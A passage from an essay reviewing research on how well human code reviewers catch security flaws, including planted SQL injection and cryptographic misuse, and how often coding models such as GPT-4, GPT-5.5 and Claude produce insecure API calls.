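Votipka and colleagues examined 94 of the programs and found 182 distinct vulnerabilities. They separated slips from failures of understanding. In a slip, programmers attempt a valid protection but make a small programming error. One team tried to stop attackers from resending old messages by comparing each incoming nonce with a list of those already seen, but forgot to add new nonces to the list, so the comparison never found a match. In a failure of understanding, programmers either omit a protection because they do not realise they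 need it, or apply one wrongly because they misunderstand how it works, as with the restarting counter.

Slips appeared in 21% of the programs and failures of understanding in 78%. The difference was largest in a task where teams had to build a secure log, mainly by encrypting a file and protecting it from tampering. Only 1 of the 53 vulnerabilities in that task was a slip.

About three quarters of the teams had taken a series of online courses that included software security and cryptography. The lectures covered every protection the tasks needed, but 55% of those teams still left out at least one of the less obvious ones. Votipka and colleagues found that neither development experience nor security training had a significant effect on the flaws teams introduced, and they judge that any effect is probably small.

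The attacking phase is closer to code review, since teams read other people's source code to find flaws. They exploited 38 of the 39 slips, but only 12 of the 26 cases in which a program used a fixed value where it needed an unpredictable one. Some teams may have noticed a fixed value, which is all a reviewer has to do, and then given up on it because a reused initialisation vector can be easy to see but laborious to exploit.

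The near-perfect score on slips is also weak evidence of how many slips a single reviewer would find, because an average of 27 teams examined each program. If each team independently had only a 12% chance of exploiting a flaw, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − (1 − 0.12)²⁷, or about 97%. The contest therefore shows only that a large group of motivated readers will find almost every slip.

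In Parker and colleagues' study, teams that had built a qualifying program themselves found significantly more security bugs in other teams' programs. General programming experience also seemed to help, but that trend was not statistically significant. Building the same thing may teach people where it can go wrong, although stronger teams may have been better at both building programs and finding bugs.

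### A prediction for reviewers

These findings suggest that reviewers will miss misunderstandings more often than slips, though this is an inference, since most of the evidence comes from people writing code rather than reviewing it. A reviewer who thinks that a nonce only has to change from one message to the next will approve the restarting counter for the same reason its author wrote it. Any attentive reader can spot a slip, because the code's purpose is obvious and the code doesn't achieve it. For example, a reader doesn't need to know any cryptography to see that a program searches a list it never fills.

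A reviewer helps only if they don't share the programmer's misconception. If most developers learned a call from the same misleading example, most reviewers will accept the misuse. The same could happen when a coding model has learned the call from similarly misleading public code.

In an early test, Fulton, Lewis and colleagues (*Write, Read, or Fix?*, 2024) reused two of the Python encryption tasks. Some participants wrote the code, while 37 others read finished code containing both ordinary bugs and security flaws and commented on anything they would change. The readers identified 64% of the ordinary bugs and 41% of the security flaws (75 of 185). This fits the prediction, if ordinary bugs are a reasonable proxy for slips.

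But attentive reading did not reliably expose simple errors either. The 37 readers were not allowed to run the program, and 17 of them missed a bug that would have crashed it as soon as it ran.

About half the readers noticed a fixed initialisation vector, but only 11 of the 37 noticed an insecure encryption mode. Two readers objected that the code had no initialisation vector but didn't notice that it used ECB, a mode that doesn't take one.

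Comparing readers with writers shows that the prediction may be too optimistic. None of the 17 people who wrote code with cryptography.io used a fixed initialisation vector or an insecure mode. Of the 18 who read code that used the same library, 6 missed the fixed vector and 11 missed the insecure mode. The library's simple functions and secure examples help writers avoid these choices without understanding them, but they help readers much less in recognising them. A developer who has always written safe code with a good library may therefore still be bad at judging whether other people's code is safe.

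Participants across the whole experiment averaged only 1.2 years of security experience, and many were students, so the results may not apply to specialists.

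## Code review experiments with planted vulnerabilities

Researchers can measure a detection rate directly by planting a known flaw in a code change and asking people to review it. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, did this with 146 participants, most of them working developers. About two thirds of reviewers found a well-known flaw, but only about a fifth found an obscure one, even though it takes no special knowledge to understand.

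### A famous flaw and an obscure one

The change added about 140 lines to a Java program, across two classes and six methods, for managing employees' holidays. The experiment ran on a website that displayed the code much like the popular review tool Gerrit. Braz and colleagues recruited participants through forums, chat channels, social media and personal contacts, and at first told them only that the study was about how to improve code review. Of the 146 participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience.

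The website randomly gave 80 participants a version with an SQL injection and 66 a version with an unchecked quantity. SQL is a language for querying databases. In condensed form, the injection was:

```java
int getEmployeeLevel(String employeeID) throws SQLException {
    String query = "SELECT * FROM tblemployees WHERE employeeID='"
                   + employeeID + "'";
    ResultSet rs = ConnectionPool.getInstance().executeQuery(query);
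    // reads the level from the first row of the result
}
```

The method pastes the caller's text into the query, much as `setDate` in the Java puzzles pasted text into a system command. If a caller supplies `' OR '1'='1` instead of an ID, the condition becomes true for every employee and the database returns the whole table. This is API misuse because database libraries offer a safe alternative, in which the program sends a query with a placeholder and passes the ID separately. The database then never treats the ID as part of the query.

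The other version accepted a whole number from the user without checking its range, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. For example, in a program that subtracts the days requested from an employee's allowance, a request for −5 days would add five. This flaw is a missing check rather than a misused library function.

| | SQL injection | Unchecked quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 80 | 66 |
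| Found the flaw in the first review | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it only after a warning | 13 of the other 28 (46%) | 7 of the other 52 (13%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

The paper's text gives the first-review figure for the quantity flaw as 18%, but its counts give 21%. Braz and colleagues also write that developers were seven times more likely to find the injection, but that figure is an odds ratio (6.9, 95% interval 3.3 to 14.6). The probability of finding it was about three times as high.

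Reviewers of the quantity flaw do not seem to have tried less hard than reviewers of the injection. Both versions of the code also contained an ordinary bug in how they handled an unusual case. 56% of the quantity-flaw reviewers found it, compared with 49% of the injection reviewers, a difference that was not statistically significant. Finding the ordinary bug was not significantly related to finding the vulnerability either, so a reviewer who is good at catching functional errors may not be good at catching security flaws.

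Braz and colleagues think the injection was easier to find because the attack is familiar. Database queries built from pasted text appear in textbooks and a well-known web comic. Participants' explanations support this view. Of those who found the injection, 18 mentioned that it was common or easy to notice, and 13 mentioned previous experience with it. One wrote, "whenever I see an SQL statement, I consider the possibility of injection". People who found the quantity flaw more often credited a general habit, such as checking all user input.

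This explanation is plausible, but the experiment used only one flaw of each kind, and the two differ in other ways. The injection is visible bad code, while the quantity flaw is a missing check. Reviewers may also see a negative number as a business-rule issue rather than a security issue. An experiment with several flaws of each kind could separate these explanations.

The high detection rate for the injection is therefore a poor guide to how often reviewers catch API misuse in general. The AES call with no mode is more like the quantity flaw, because both are omissions. Spotting the AES problem also requires knowledge of Java that spotting the quantity flaw does not, so reviewers might well catch it less than 21% of the time.

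An overall detection rate is also hard to interpret unless the mix of flaws is known. Suppose half of the flaws in a company's changes resemble the injection and half resemble the quantity flaw. A reviewer with the detection rates above would catch 43% of them. If a static analyser then removed 90% of the injection-like flaws before review, the same reviewer would catch only 25% of the remaining flaws. The code would be safer, but the company would overestimate its reviewers if it still assumed a 43% detection rate. The rate would also fall if coding models stopped producing textbook flaws sooner than obscure ones.

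### What happened when researchers warned reviewers

Blindspots can come from inattention or missing knowledge. A warning can distinguish the two because it should help people who know about a flaw but were not thinking about security, and do little for people who do not know about it.

After the first review, Braz and colleagues revealed that the study was about security and asked participants about their knowledge and habits. They then said that the change contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited anyone who had not found it to look again. Of the 80 people who had missed the vulnerability the first time, 20 found it on the second look.

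Nearly half of the reviewers who missed the injection did so through inattention. Most of those who found it on the second look said they had needed a reminder to focus on security. Three said they had noticed the problem the first time but were not confident enough to report it, so the warning also encouraged people to report what they had noticed. Those who still missed the injection most often cited a lack of knowledge or experience.

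The quantity flaw is harder to explain this way. Reviewers need no security training to see that a number might be negative, yet 45 of the 52 who missed the flaw the first time missed it again. When they learned the answer, only six blamed a lack of knowledge or experience. Ten blamed inattention, and nine said they had concentrated on other parts of the code. A warning about "a vulnerability" may lead reviewers to look for familiar flaws, such as injections, and to stop when they don't find one.

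Eight people had also mistaken the ordinary bug for the vulnerability. Participants could skip the second review if they thought they had already found the vulnerability, so some of the eight may never have looked again. The 13% may therefore understate how much a warning helps.

In other respects the experiment probably overstates the benefit of warnings. Nobody took a second look without a warning, so some of the 20 might have found the flaw just by rereading the code. The significance test cannot rule this out. It compares the number of people who went from missing the flaw to finding it with the number who went the other way, but the design allowed only the first kind of change, and 20 changes in one direction with none in the other will always look significant. The warning was also true for every participant. In real work, a standing instruction to look for vulnerabilities applies mostly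 to code without any, where it can produce only false alarms.

*Less is More* (2022) describes a later experiment that avoided the problem of the second look by giving separate groups different instructions before they started. Some participants got only general instructions, some were told to look for security issues, and others were also given a checklist. Telling participants to look for security issues significantly improved detection.

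To store passwords securely, a program should combine each one with a salt and put the result through a deliberately slow function, so that a thief who steals the database cannot quickly guess the passwords. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked freelance developers to review code that stored passwords insecurely, and prompted half of them to consider security. Almost half of the freelancers wanted to release the insecure code. The prompt significantly raised their awareness of security, but that does not show that they identified what was wrong with the code.

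A prompt can have a large effect when people write code. In an earlier experiment, *Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina et al., 2020), freelancers programmed the password storage themselves. Only 5 of 21 stored the passwords securely without a prompt, compared with 15 of 22 with one. A programmer asked for secure password storage knows what to look up, and good instructions are easy to find. A reviewer told only that there is a vulnerability somewhere in 140 lines has no such starting point. This may be why the warning in the holiday program helped less, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

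### Paid reviewers and false alarms

Braz and colleagues did not report false alarms. A study described in the Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection* is a better source for those. In it, 30 paid participants reviewed the security of a content management system, a program for running a website, and knew from the start that they were looking for vulnerabilities.

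The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three types: SQL injection; cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run their code in another visitor's browser; and cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker tricks a visitor's browser into sending a request the visitor did not intend. None of the 30 reviewers found all seven. Overall effectiveness was low and varied greatly from person to person.

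Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. This matters because reviewers can differ in how readily they report a suspicion as well as in how well they judge code. Psychologists separate these with signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to tell flawed from clean cases as

*d*′ = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who detects 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean changes has a *d*′ of about 2.1. A colleague who detects only 50% of flaws but raises a false alarm on just 1.7% of clean changes has the same *d*′. Neither is better at judging code. One of them just reports more of their suspicions.

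Some of the variation among the 30 reviewers may therefore reflect caution rather than skill. Warnings and security instructions may also make reviewers more cautious without making them better at finding flaws. A company may still want its reviewers to report more if a missed flaw costs far more than a false alarm, but it can expect them to spend more time on code that turns out to be fine.

### Cryptographic flaws and the effect of passing tests

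SQL injection is a well-known problem, so it is useful to compare it with flaws in cryptographic code. The reading experiment by Fulton and colleagues, in which 37 people found 75 of 185 planted security flaws, allows a comparison by type:

| Planted flaw | Readers who noticed it (of 37) |
|---|---|
| Fixed initialisation vector | 18 |
| Fixed salt | 17 |
| Weak hash or key derivation function | 17 |
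| Too few rounds of key derivation | 12 |
| Insecure mode | 11 |

A key derivation function turns a password into an encryption key by repeating a calculation for many rounds, which slows an attacker's guesses. These figures are 37 minus the number of misses, which gives 12 people who noticed the low number of rounds, but the paper's text says 10.

The detection rate for every flaw in the table falls between the rates for the SQL injection and the quantity flaw. The comparison is rough, however. Fulton's participants had short, self-contained tasks and were told to judge whether the code was correct, which should have made flaws easier to find than in Braz's longer change, but they had little security experience.

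Readers proposed a working fix for 61 of the 75 flaws they found. Those 61 were about a third of all the flaws planted. Several people who spotted the low number of rounds suggested raising it to 1,000, the figure in PyCrypto's documentation, although the recommended number at the time was 10,000. With a tenth of the rounds, an attacker can test about ten times as many passwords for the same effort. A review comment like this counts as a detection, but an author who followed it would still end up with weak code.

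The readers raised few false alarms. They reported eight issues that were not planted and that the researchers did not count as vulnerabilities. Some of these were reasonable suggestions, such as adding a check for tampering. But the two small tasks contained five security flaws, so a reader who suspected a problem was often right. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often the same people would object to clean code in ordinary work, where flaws are much rarer.

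Fulton and colleagues also gave the flawed code to 40 other people, who could edit it, run it and try it against a set of tests. None of the planted security flaws made a test fail. These participants found only 24 of 200 security flaws, or 12%, compared with 41% for the readers. All 40 began by running the code, and 31 moved on as soon as it ran successfully.

This suggests that passing tests can do harm by persuading people that the code is finished. Reviewers of model-written code may often be in a similar position, because pull requests often list passed tests and coding agents can run tests before they submit a change. However, unlike the readers, the people who ran the code had to repair what they found. Both groups could also earn a bonus for finding most of the functional bugs, which tests find efficiently, but not for finding security flaws. An experiment that showed test results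 to only some reviewers would give a clearer answer.

### Which kinds of expertise helped

Braz and colleagues fitted a statistical model with 24 variables to the results of the first review to see what distinguished successful reviewers. Besides the type of flaw, the only significant variables were how often participants thought about vulnerabilities while writing code and how often they had reviewed code in the past year. Years of professional development and years of Java experience were not significant.

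The published coefficients can be turned into odds ratios. For a coefficient *b* with standard error *s*, the ratio is e^*b* and its 95% interval runs from e^(*b* − 1.96*s*) to e^(*b* + 1.96*s*). Some of the results are:

| Characteristic of the reviewer | Odds ratio per step | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks about vulnerabilities while coding | 2.9 | 1.3 to 6.7 |
| Reviews code often | 2.6 | 1.2 to 5.9 |
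| Thinks about vulnerabilities while reviewing | 1.9 | 0.8 to 4.4 |
| Has taken security courses or training | 1.3 | 0.4 to 4.2 |
| Years of work on database applications | 1.2 | 0.7 to 2.0 |
| Looks for vulnerabilities as part of the job | 0.7 | 0.4 to 1.3 |

These estimates are fragile. Only 66 people found their flaw, fewer than three per variable, while a common rule of thumb is about ten. With this many variables, about one would appear significant by chance even if none mattered. Participants also answered the questions about their security habits after the first review, when they knew what the study was about, so someone who had just reported an injection may have been more willing to describe themselves as security-minded. The result for thinking about vulnerabilities while coding is more credible because *Less is More* found the same relationship with different flaws.

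General experience has not been shown to help in these reviews. The dissertation study's results are consistent with those of Braz and colleagues. Neither experience nor education correlated with how well its 30 reviewers did, but 30 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. With that sample size, a correlation must reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the study would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about two times in three. Braz and colleagues give no estimate for years of professional work in the first review, but in their model of the second look, its odds ratio was 1.3, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.4. As in the puzzle experiments, a large benefit from general experience looks unlikely, but a useful one remains possible.

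Frequent reviewing is different from long programming experience, because someone can program for twenty years and seldom review anything. If frequent reviewing makes people better reviewers, a team would do better to choose a colleague who reviews every day than the one with the longest career. But companies may also give more reviewing to people who are already good at it.

When Braz and colleagues tested one variable at a time, people who had taken security courses, knew about vulnerabilities or kept up to date with security were more likely to find the injection, but none of these variables was significant in the full model. This may be partly because they overlap with each other and with the habit of thinking about vulnerabilities, so the model cannot separate their effects. If so, security knowledge might help mainly by making people think about attacks at the right moment.

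Participants who look for vulnerabilities as part of their job are the closest group to security specialists in this experiment, and they did no better than the others and, if anything, slightly worse. But many companies make every developer responsible for security, so this group may include few full-time security specialists. The study also did not recruit specialists as a separate group or check participants' skill at finding flaws, so it gives little guidance on whether a company should pay for a specialist review. A convincing test would give the same changes, some clean and some flawed, to practising security reviewers and to equally experienced developers from other fields.

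Knowledge of the particular API is, in principle, the kind of expertise most likely to help, since a reviewer who does not know that a call is dangerous has little reason to object to it. Some participants credited their success to familiarity with SQL injection, and others blamed ignorance for missing it, which is consistent with this idea. But people often explain their own performance wrongly. Years of work on database applications made no clear difference, although that result combines participants who were shown the injection with participants who were shown the quantity flaw, where database experience should not matter. A quiz about the relevant calls before the review, or a short lesson given to half of the participants, would test this kind of expertise much better.

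### What the experiments leave out

Braz and colleagues wrote new code for their experiment so that no participant would already know it. This made the comparison fair but removed one of the main strengths of a real reviewer, which is knowledge of the codebase. Someone who maintains the holiday system may remember that every other query uses placeholders, or that another part of the program already rejects negative numbers. Familiarity can also lead people to skim. But it is probably essential for catching flaws that depend on distant parts of the program, like the restarting nonce counter in the cash machine program.

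The participants also worked alone. If each reviewer independently had a 21% chance of finding the quantity flaw, at least one of two reviewers would find it 38% of the time, and at least one of five would find it about 70% of the time. In practice their chances are unlikely to be independent, because colleagues often share training and habits, and each may rely on the other to be thorough. But colleagues can answer each other's questions about an unfamiliar call.

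The effects of time and motivation are harder to assess. Volunteers in an online study have no deadline and no queue of other changes, but they also have little to lose if they miss something. Braz and colleagues offered a five-dollar donation to charity for each completed review and removed participants who had clearly not taken the task seriously. The researchers expect people to be more attentive when reviewing their own projects. They also warn that larger changes would be harder to review than theirs, in which everything a reviewer needed to see the flaw was on one page. A reviewer who receives several long pull requests from coding agents in a day has more at stake than these participants, but can probably give each line less attention.

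## Measurements of the API errors that coding models make

Braz and colleagues found that reviewers' success depends heavily on which flaws the code contains, so it matters which API errors coding models make. Models make many of the same errors as people, since they learn from people's code, but the proportions differ, and models also call functions that do not exist. No human reviewers examined the code in the studies that measured these errors, so any conclusions about code review are inferences.

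### ChatGPT and Java's security libraries

*An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, by the team that reviewed 69 papers on misuse, provides an early baseline. In September 2023, Mousavi and colleagues gave GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, 48 short Java tasks and collected 30 answers to each. The tasks called for a security function, such as storing a password or opening an encrypted connection, but did not stress secure coding. The researchers checked whether each program compiled, whether it used the intended API, and whether it used that API securely. In this table, each percentage is a share of the programs that passed the previous check:

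| API | Compiled | Used the right API | Misused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java cryptography | 91% | 99% | 62% |
| Java secure connections | 76% | 72% | 85% |
| Google sign-in (OAuth) | 32% | 98% | 100% |
| Android fingerprint check | 34% | 30% | 100% |

The cryptography results matter most for reviewers. GPT-4 nearly always picked the right part of the library and usually wrote code that compiled, so little in its programs looked out of place, but most of them contained a misuse. The misuse rate was 3% for random numbers and 19% for hashing, but 100% for storing keys and for symmetric encryption, in which one key both encrypts and decrypts. Most of the symmetric encryption programs used ECB mode, which the researchers partly blame on Java's default mode, as in the AES example.

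They also note that 62% is close to the 64% of cryptographic calls that an analyser rejected in open-source Java projects. But the 62% is a share of generated programs, each counted as misuse if any part of it is wrong, while the 64% is a share of individual calls. If a typical program contained two calls that could go wrong independently, a 38% misuse rate per call would be enough to produce a 62% rate per program. The studies also used different analysers and different mixes of tasks. Misuse was clearly common in both kinds of code, but the similar figures do not show that GPT-4 was as error-prone as people.

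### Newer models on the same tasks

Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, reran the 36 tasks that use Java's two built-in libraries. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and an April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Combining GPT-4's results for the same two libraries gives a rough comparison:

| | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.5 |
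|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled and used the right API | about 81% | 90.1% | 94.4% |
| Misuse among those programs | about 66% | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| Usable programs with no detected misuse, out of all attempts | about 28% | 37.4% | 59.8% |

Misuse fell by a little under half between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5, but more than a third of GPT-5.5's usable programs still contained it. GPT-5.5 made no detected errors in asymmetric encryption, digital signatures or random numbers. It often made errors when deriving keys from passwords, storing keys and opening secure connections, all of which require several separate security decisions.

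The 36.6% figure may overstate the problem in real projects. Lu and colleagues asked for a complete program that tests itself, which needs a password, and they counted a hard-coded password as misuse. In a real project, the password might come from a configuration file. They also turned off GPT-5.5's extended reasoning and gave it a single attempt, while coding agents can run their code and revise it. Later models may also have lower rates. On the other hand, they looked only for 13 known types of misuse, and one person reviewed all the programs, so they may have missed some errors.

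The distinction between inattention and missing knowledge is also useful for understanding models' errors. When Lu and colleagues added a general instruction to write secure, modern code, GPT-5.5's misuse rate fell by 18.9 percentage points, to about 18%. This suggests that in about half of the cases of misuse, GPT-5.5 could produce secure code but did not by default. The same instruction lowered Llama's rate by only 5.2 points. When the researchers instead supplied short descriptions of known misuse, none of GPT-5.5's 1,016 usable programs contained any misuse. The descriptions covered the same types of misuse that the researchers then looked for, which makes this result less impressive.

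*Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence that models can often do better than their default. Its researchers built 48,000 pairs of programs that differed in one cryptographic decision and compared how five models represented the insecure and secure versions internally. They then added one fixed adjustment to each model's activations, the numbers it computes while generating text. This raised the share of secure results by 5 to 15 percentage points without retraining.

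If instructions make this much difference, a reviewer could learn something from the prompt behind a change. This gives some support to the practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey, who, when reviewing AI-written code, relied more on the expertise of the person who had prompted the model.

Asking a model for security does not guarantee good cryptography, however. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025), GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote ten secure programs over ten rounds with no human correction. Requests to improve security led to the fewest flaws (38, compared with 158 for requests to add features), but cryptographic errors made up 21% of them, the highest share for any type of request. That is about eight errors, the same number as under requests for features, so the security requests reduced other flaws but not these. Some of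 the cryptographic errors arose when the model replaced standard library calls with its own code.

### A matched comparison with human code

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared models with people on the same functions. They took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from public GitHub projects. For each function, three models wrote their own version from its written description and its signature, the line that gives its name and inputs. The researchers then ran Semgrep, a static analyser, on every version. The table gives the share of functions in which Semgrep reported at least one security problem:

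| Author | Python | Java | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human developers | 5.6% | 3.0% | 8.9% |
| OpenAI model | 8.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 8.0% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

The OpenAI model was GPT-3.5 for Python and Java and gpt-oss-20B for C. These are old or small models, so the kinds of error they made are more informative than their error rates.

In Python, the biggest excess over the human code was in command injection, the flaw in the `setDate` puzzle. Semgrep reported 13,419 cases in GPT-3.5's code and 2,243 in the human code. In Java, 62% of the reports on DeepSeek-Coder's code concerned sensitive information in logs or leftover debugging code. The counts for weak cryptographic algorithms differed much less. In Python, Semgrep reported about 1,100 cases each in the human code and Qwen's, and about 1,600 to 1,700 in the code of each of the other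 two models.

The severity of the problems also depended on the language. In Java, GPT-3.5's code had about seven times as many high-severity reports as the human code, and DeepSeek-Coder's about eleven times as many. In C, the human code had the most high-severity reports, 13,565 compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models. This was mainly because people wrote more code that could overflow a memory buffer.

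The models' functions were only about half as long as the human ones, which complicates the comparison. In C, gpt-oss-20B's code had fewer reports in total than the human code, but dividing the totals by average function length gives about 12 reports per thousand lines for gpt-oss-20B and 8 for the human developers. The number of flaws per function matters more to a company deciding who should write a function, while the number per line is more relevant to a reviewer with a fixed amount of code to read.

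The two kinds of code are also imperfectly matched. The human functions came from mature projects, while the models saw nothing from the project except a short description. Improta and colleagues did not test whether the models' versions worked. They suggest that the human functions are longer partly because they handle errors and unusual cases that the models left out. If so, the two versions often did different jobs.

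Semgrep can miss flaws too. It matches patterns in the text of a function, so it can report a missing check only if a rule describes the surrounding code. It also can't tell whether another part of the program has already validated an input, or whether an attacker could reach the code, so it can raise false alarms. Improta and colleagues argue that these false alarms affect human and model code equally and so cancel out in the comparison. This is reasonable for most rules, but they acknowledge an exception for rules whose matches depend on an author's coding style, and they found that the models had a distinctive style.

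They later tested Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 difficult tasks. Semgrep reported a security problem in 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human ones. The difference was clearest in Python (28.0% compared with 15.5%), borderline in C and not statistically significant in Java. However, the researchers had selected tasks on which at least two of the older models produced similar problems, without requiring the human versions to contain any. If models tend to fail on the same tasks, this selection makes Claude look worse relative to people than it would on a random sample.

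### Misuse that people also commit

Mousavi and colleagues found 20 types of misuse in GPT-4's code, and all of them are common in human projects. They include hard-coded keys, ECB mode, predictable initialisation vectors and functions that accept any certificate.

Evidence about how people review human-written code should apply best to these errors, and the readers in Fulton and colleagues' study give a rough idea of what to expect. A reviewer may recognise such a call from colleagues' code, or may share the misconception behind it.

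Models may repeat an error far more consistently than a team of people would. In six of the 12 kinds of task, including symmetric encryption and certificate validation, every usable program from Llama 3.3 contained a misuse. If ten changes contain ten different flaws, and a reviewer has an even chance of knowing about each, the reviewer will catch about five. If all ten contain the same flaw, the reviewer will catch all of them or none. The average is the same, but a single gap in the reviewer's knowledge lets every flaw through. Because the flaw is the same each time, one short lesson or one rule in an analyser could also prevent all ten.

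Using a second model might not add much variety to the flaws. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same three office automation tasks. Of the 17 types of flaw in the resulting scripts, nine appeared in code from all three models. This is weak evidence because there were only nine scripts, and an AI tool, Claude Code, identified the flaws. Kahn and Hastings told it to list at most five per script, and it listed five every time, so the similar totals for the three models may mostly reflect that limit.

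Some of this misuse is hard to see even when the author has followed part of the rule. Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, print a program from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that reuses a nonce. In condensed form, with the variables renamed:

```rust
let n = ChaCha20Poly1305::generate_nonce(&mut OsRng);
let first = cipher.encrypt(&n, message);

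// further down
let second = cipher.encrypt(&n, payload);
```

Both calls to `encrypt` use the same nonce under the same key, which is a mistake. The first line correctly generates a random nonce, and each call is fine on its own. As with the restarting counter in the cash machine program, a reviewer has to connect pieces of code that may be far apart. The compiler accepts the code, and CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, did not report the problem.

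Outdated choices are a milder kind of error. Most of GPT-4's working fingerprint programs used an Android API that Google had deprecated in 2018. In some cases GPT-4 wrote code that used MD5, a broken hash function, and then recommended a stronger one in the explanation below the code. A reviewer would not see that recommendation if the pull request contained only the code.

### Invented functions

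GPT-4 sometimes imported libraries that do not exist or added an irrelevant word to the name of a real one. Elsayed and colleagues found the same type of error in cryptographic code written in Rust, a language with a strict compiler. Of 240 programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder, 56 compiled. Of the 184 that did not compile, 41.3% called functions that the researchers classed as non-existent.

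That percentage may include some real functions that the models called incorrectly. One of the researchers' examples is `generate_nonce`, but the program above uses a function of that name and compiles. Many of the 240 programs may also have been nearly identical, because the researchers generated ten for each combination of model, algorithm and prompt, with the models' randomness set to zero.

When the prompt made a model first explain how to generate keys and nonces securely, only 4 of 60 programs compiled, compared with 21 of 60 under the plainest prompt. Invented functions, most often for generating nonces, appeared in 82% of the failures. A reviewer who read such code without building it might well approve it, because the invented names often describe what the program should do.

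Few of these errors should reach a reviewer if the project builds every change first. Coding agents can also build and run their own code. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), two such agents produced 400 web applications, and 386 of them ran. Web applications are easier to build than cryptographic Rust, so the two success rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that invented functions matter much less once an agent can test its work.

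A build does not catch every invented function. Python and JavaScript usually look up a function only when the program reaches the call, so a call to an invented function in a rarely used branch can go unnoticed until a test or a user triggers it. The most useful question for a reviewer is therefore probably whether anything has run that line, and asking it requires no knowledge of security.

### Missing checks in otherwise tidy code

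All of GPT-4's programs for opening a secure connection failed to verify the server's hostname, and GPT-5.5 still had substantial trouble with this task. Kahn and Hastings' list includes scripts that accept web addresses and email recipients without validating them, and requests with no time limit. In all these cases, the code works in normal use, and the error is a missing check or time limit.

Missing checks are probably the hardest of the models' API errors for a reviewer to catch, because nothing in the code shows that they are missing. Most of Braz and colleagues' reviewers missed the quantity flaw, which was a missing check.

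Tidy code might make this worse. The older models in Improta and colleagues' comparison wrote short functions with few branches, which score well on standard measures of maintainability. But after the researchers adjusted for length, a function's complexity and the predictability of its structure were at most weakly correlated with its number of security problems, in both human and model code, with no correlation stronger than 0.21. A reviewer who reads only complicated functions carefully would therefore miss many of the problems. Reviewers also can't rely on short length as a sign that something is missing, because Claude Opus 4.8's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java.

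An input that a function accepts but never uses can be a clue that the model left out a step, though it can also be harmless. In Python, an analyser found about 213,000 unused inputs in Qwen's code and 27,000 in the human code. This clue may be becoming less useful, since the overall mix of defects in Claude's code was close to that in the human code.

Andročec measured omissions in complete applications. He wrote 100 specifications and gave each to two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex running GPT-5.5. Each agent built every application twice, once from the plain specification and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. Several scanners examined the code and the running applications. The study had no human-written version for comparison, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit the problems the scanners reported.

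The plain applications had about 20 reported problems each with either agent, and those whose prompts included the security paragraph had about 13 or 14. Most of the improvement came from settings such as security headers, which tell a visitor's browser to apply extra protections, and the attributes that protect login cookies. The agents often left these out unless the prompt asked for them. Omitting a cookie's protective attributes is much like calling AES without specifying a mode, because the application still works but the unset option creates a risk. High-severity problems in the applications' own code also fell, from 103 to 54 across the 200 applications of each type.

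About half of the reports came from a scanner that observed the running application. This suggests a reviewer might find a missing header more easily by looking at what the server sends than by reading the code.

The security paragraph also changed which APIs the applications used. The number of outside packages they declared roughly doubled, and high-severity warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. In applications built with Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, three packages accounted for all the warnings that came only from newly added packages. One was `bcrypt`, a library for hashing passwords, which at the time brought in build tools with known vulnerabilities. Twelve applications used only alternatives that did the same jobs without those tools, and they had no high-severity warnings. This comparison is only suggestive because the agents chose the packages themselves,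 and a warning about a build tool does not mean that an attacker can exploit the finished application. But a reviewer who checks only that the code hashes passwords correctly would miss the problem, because it appears in the list of packages.

Omissions are easier to notice when a model removes an existing check. In one of Shukla and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o was asked to make a function faster and deleted a bounds check, which keeps a program within its allotted memory. A pull request would show the deleted line, which the reviewer could question. There would be no such line if the model had written the function from scratch without the check.

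## Experiments on trust in machine-written code

A missing check is hard to notice whether a person or a model wrote the code. Many developers suspect that reviewers are also less careful with a model's code because it looks so competent. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that people make mistakes for many reasons, such as overconfidence or an ambiguous specification, so a reviewer who thinks differently from the author has a fair chance of noticing the fault. But a language model builds its output from likely continuations, so even its faulty code tends to look right. Spinellis adds that people often check automated systems less because they trust them too much, which psychologists call automation bias.

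Working developers describe something similar. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners write about reviewing, calls the polished look of AI code "surface plausibility". One contributor warned that login code "looks correct" to anyone who isn't thinking like an attacker.

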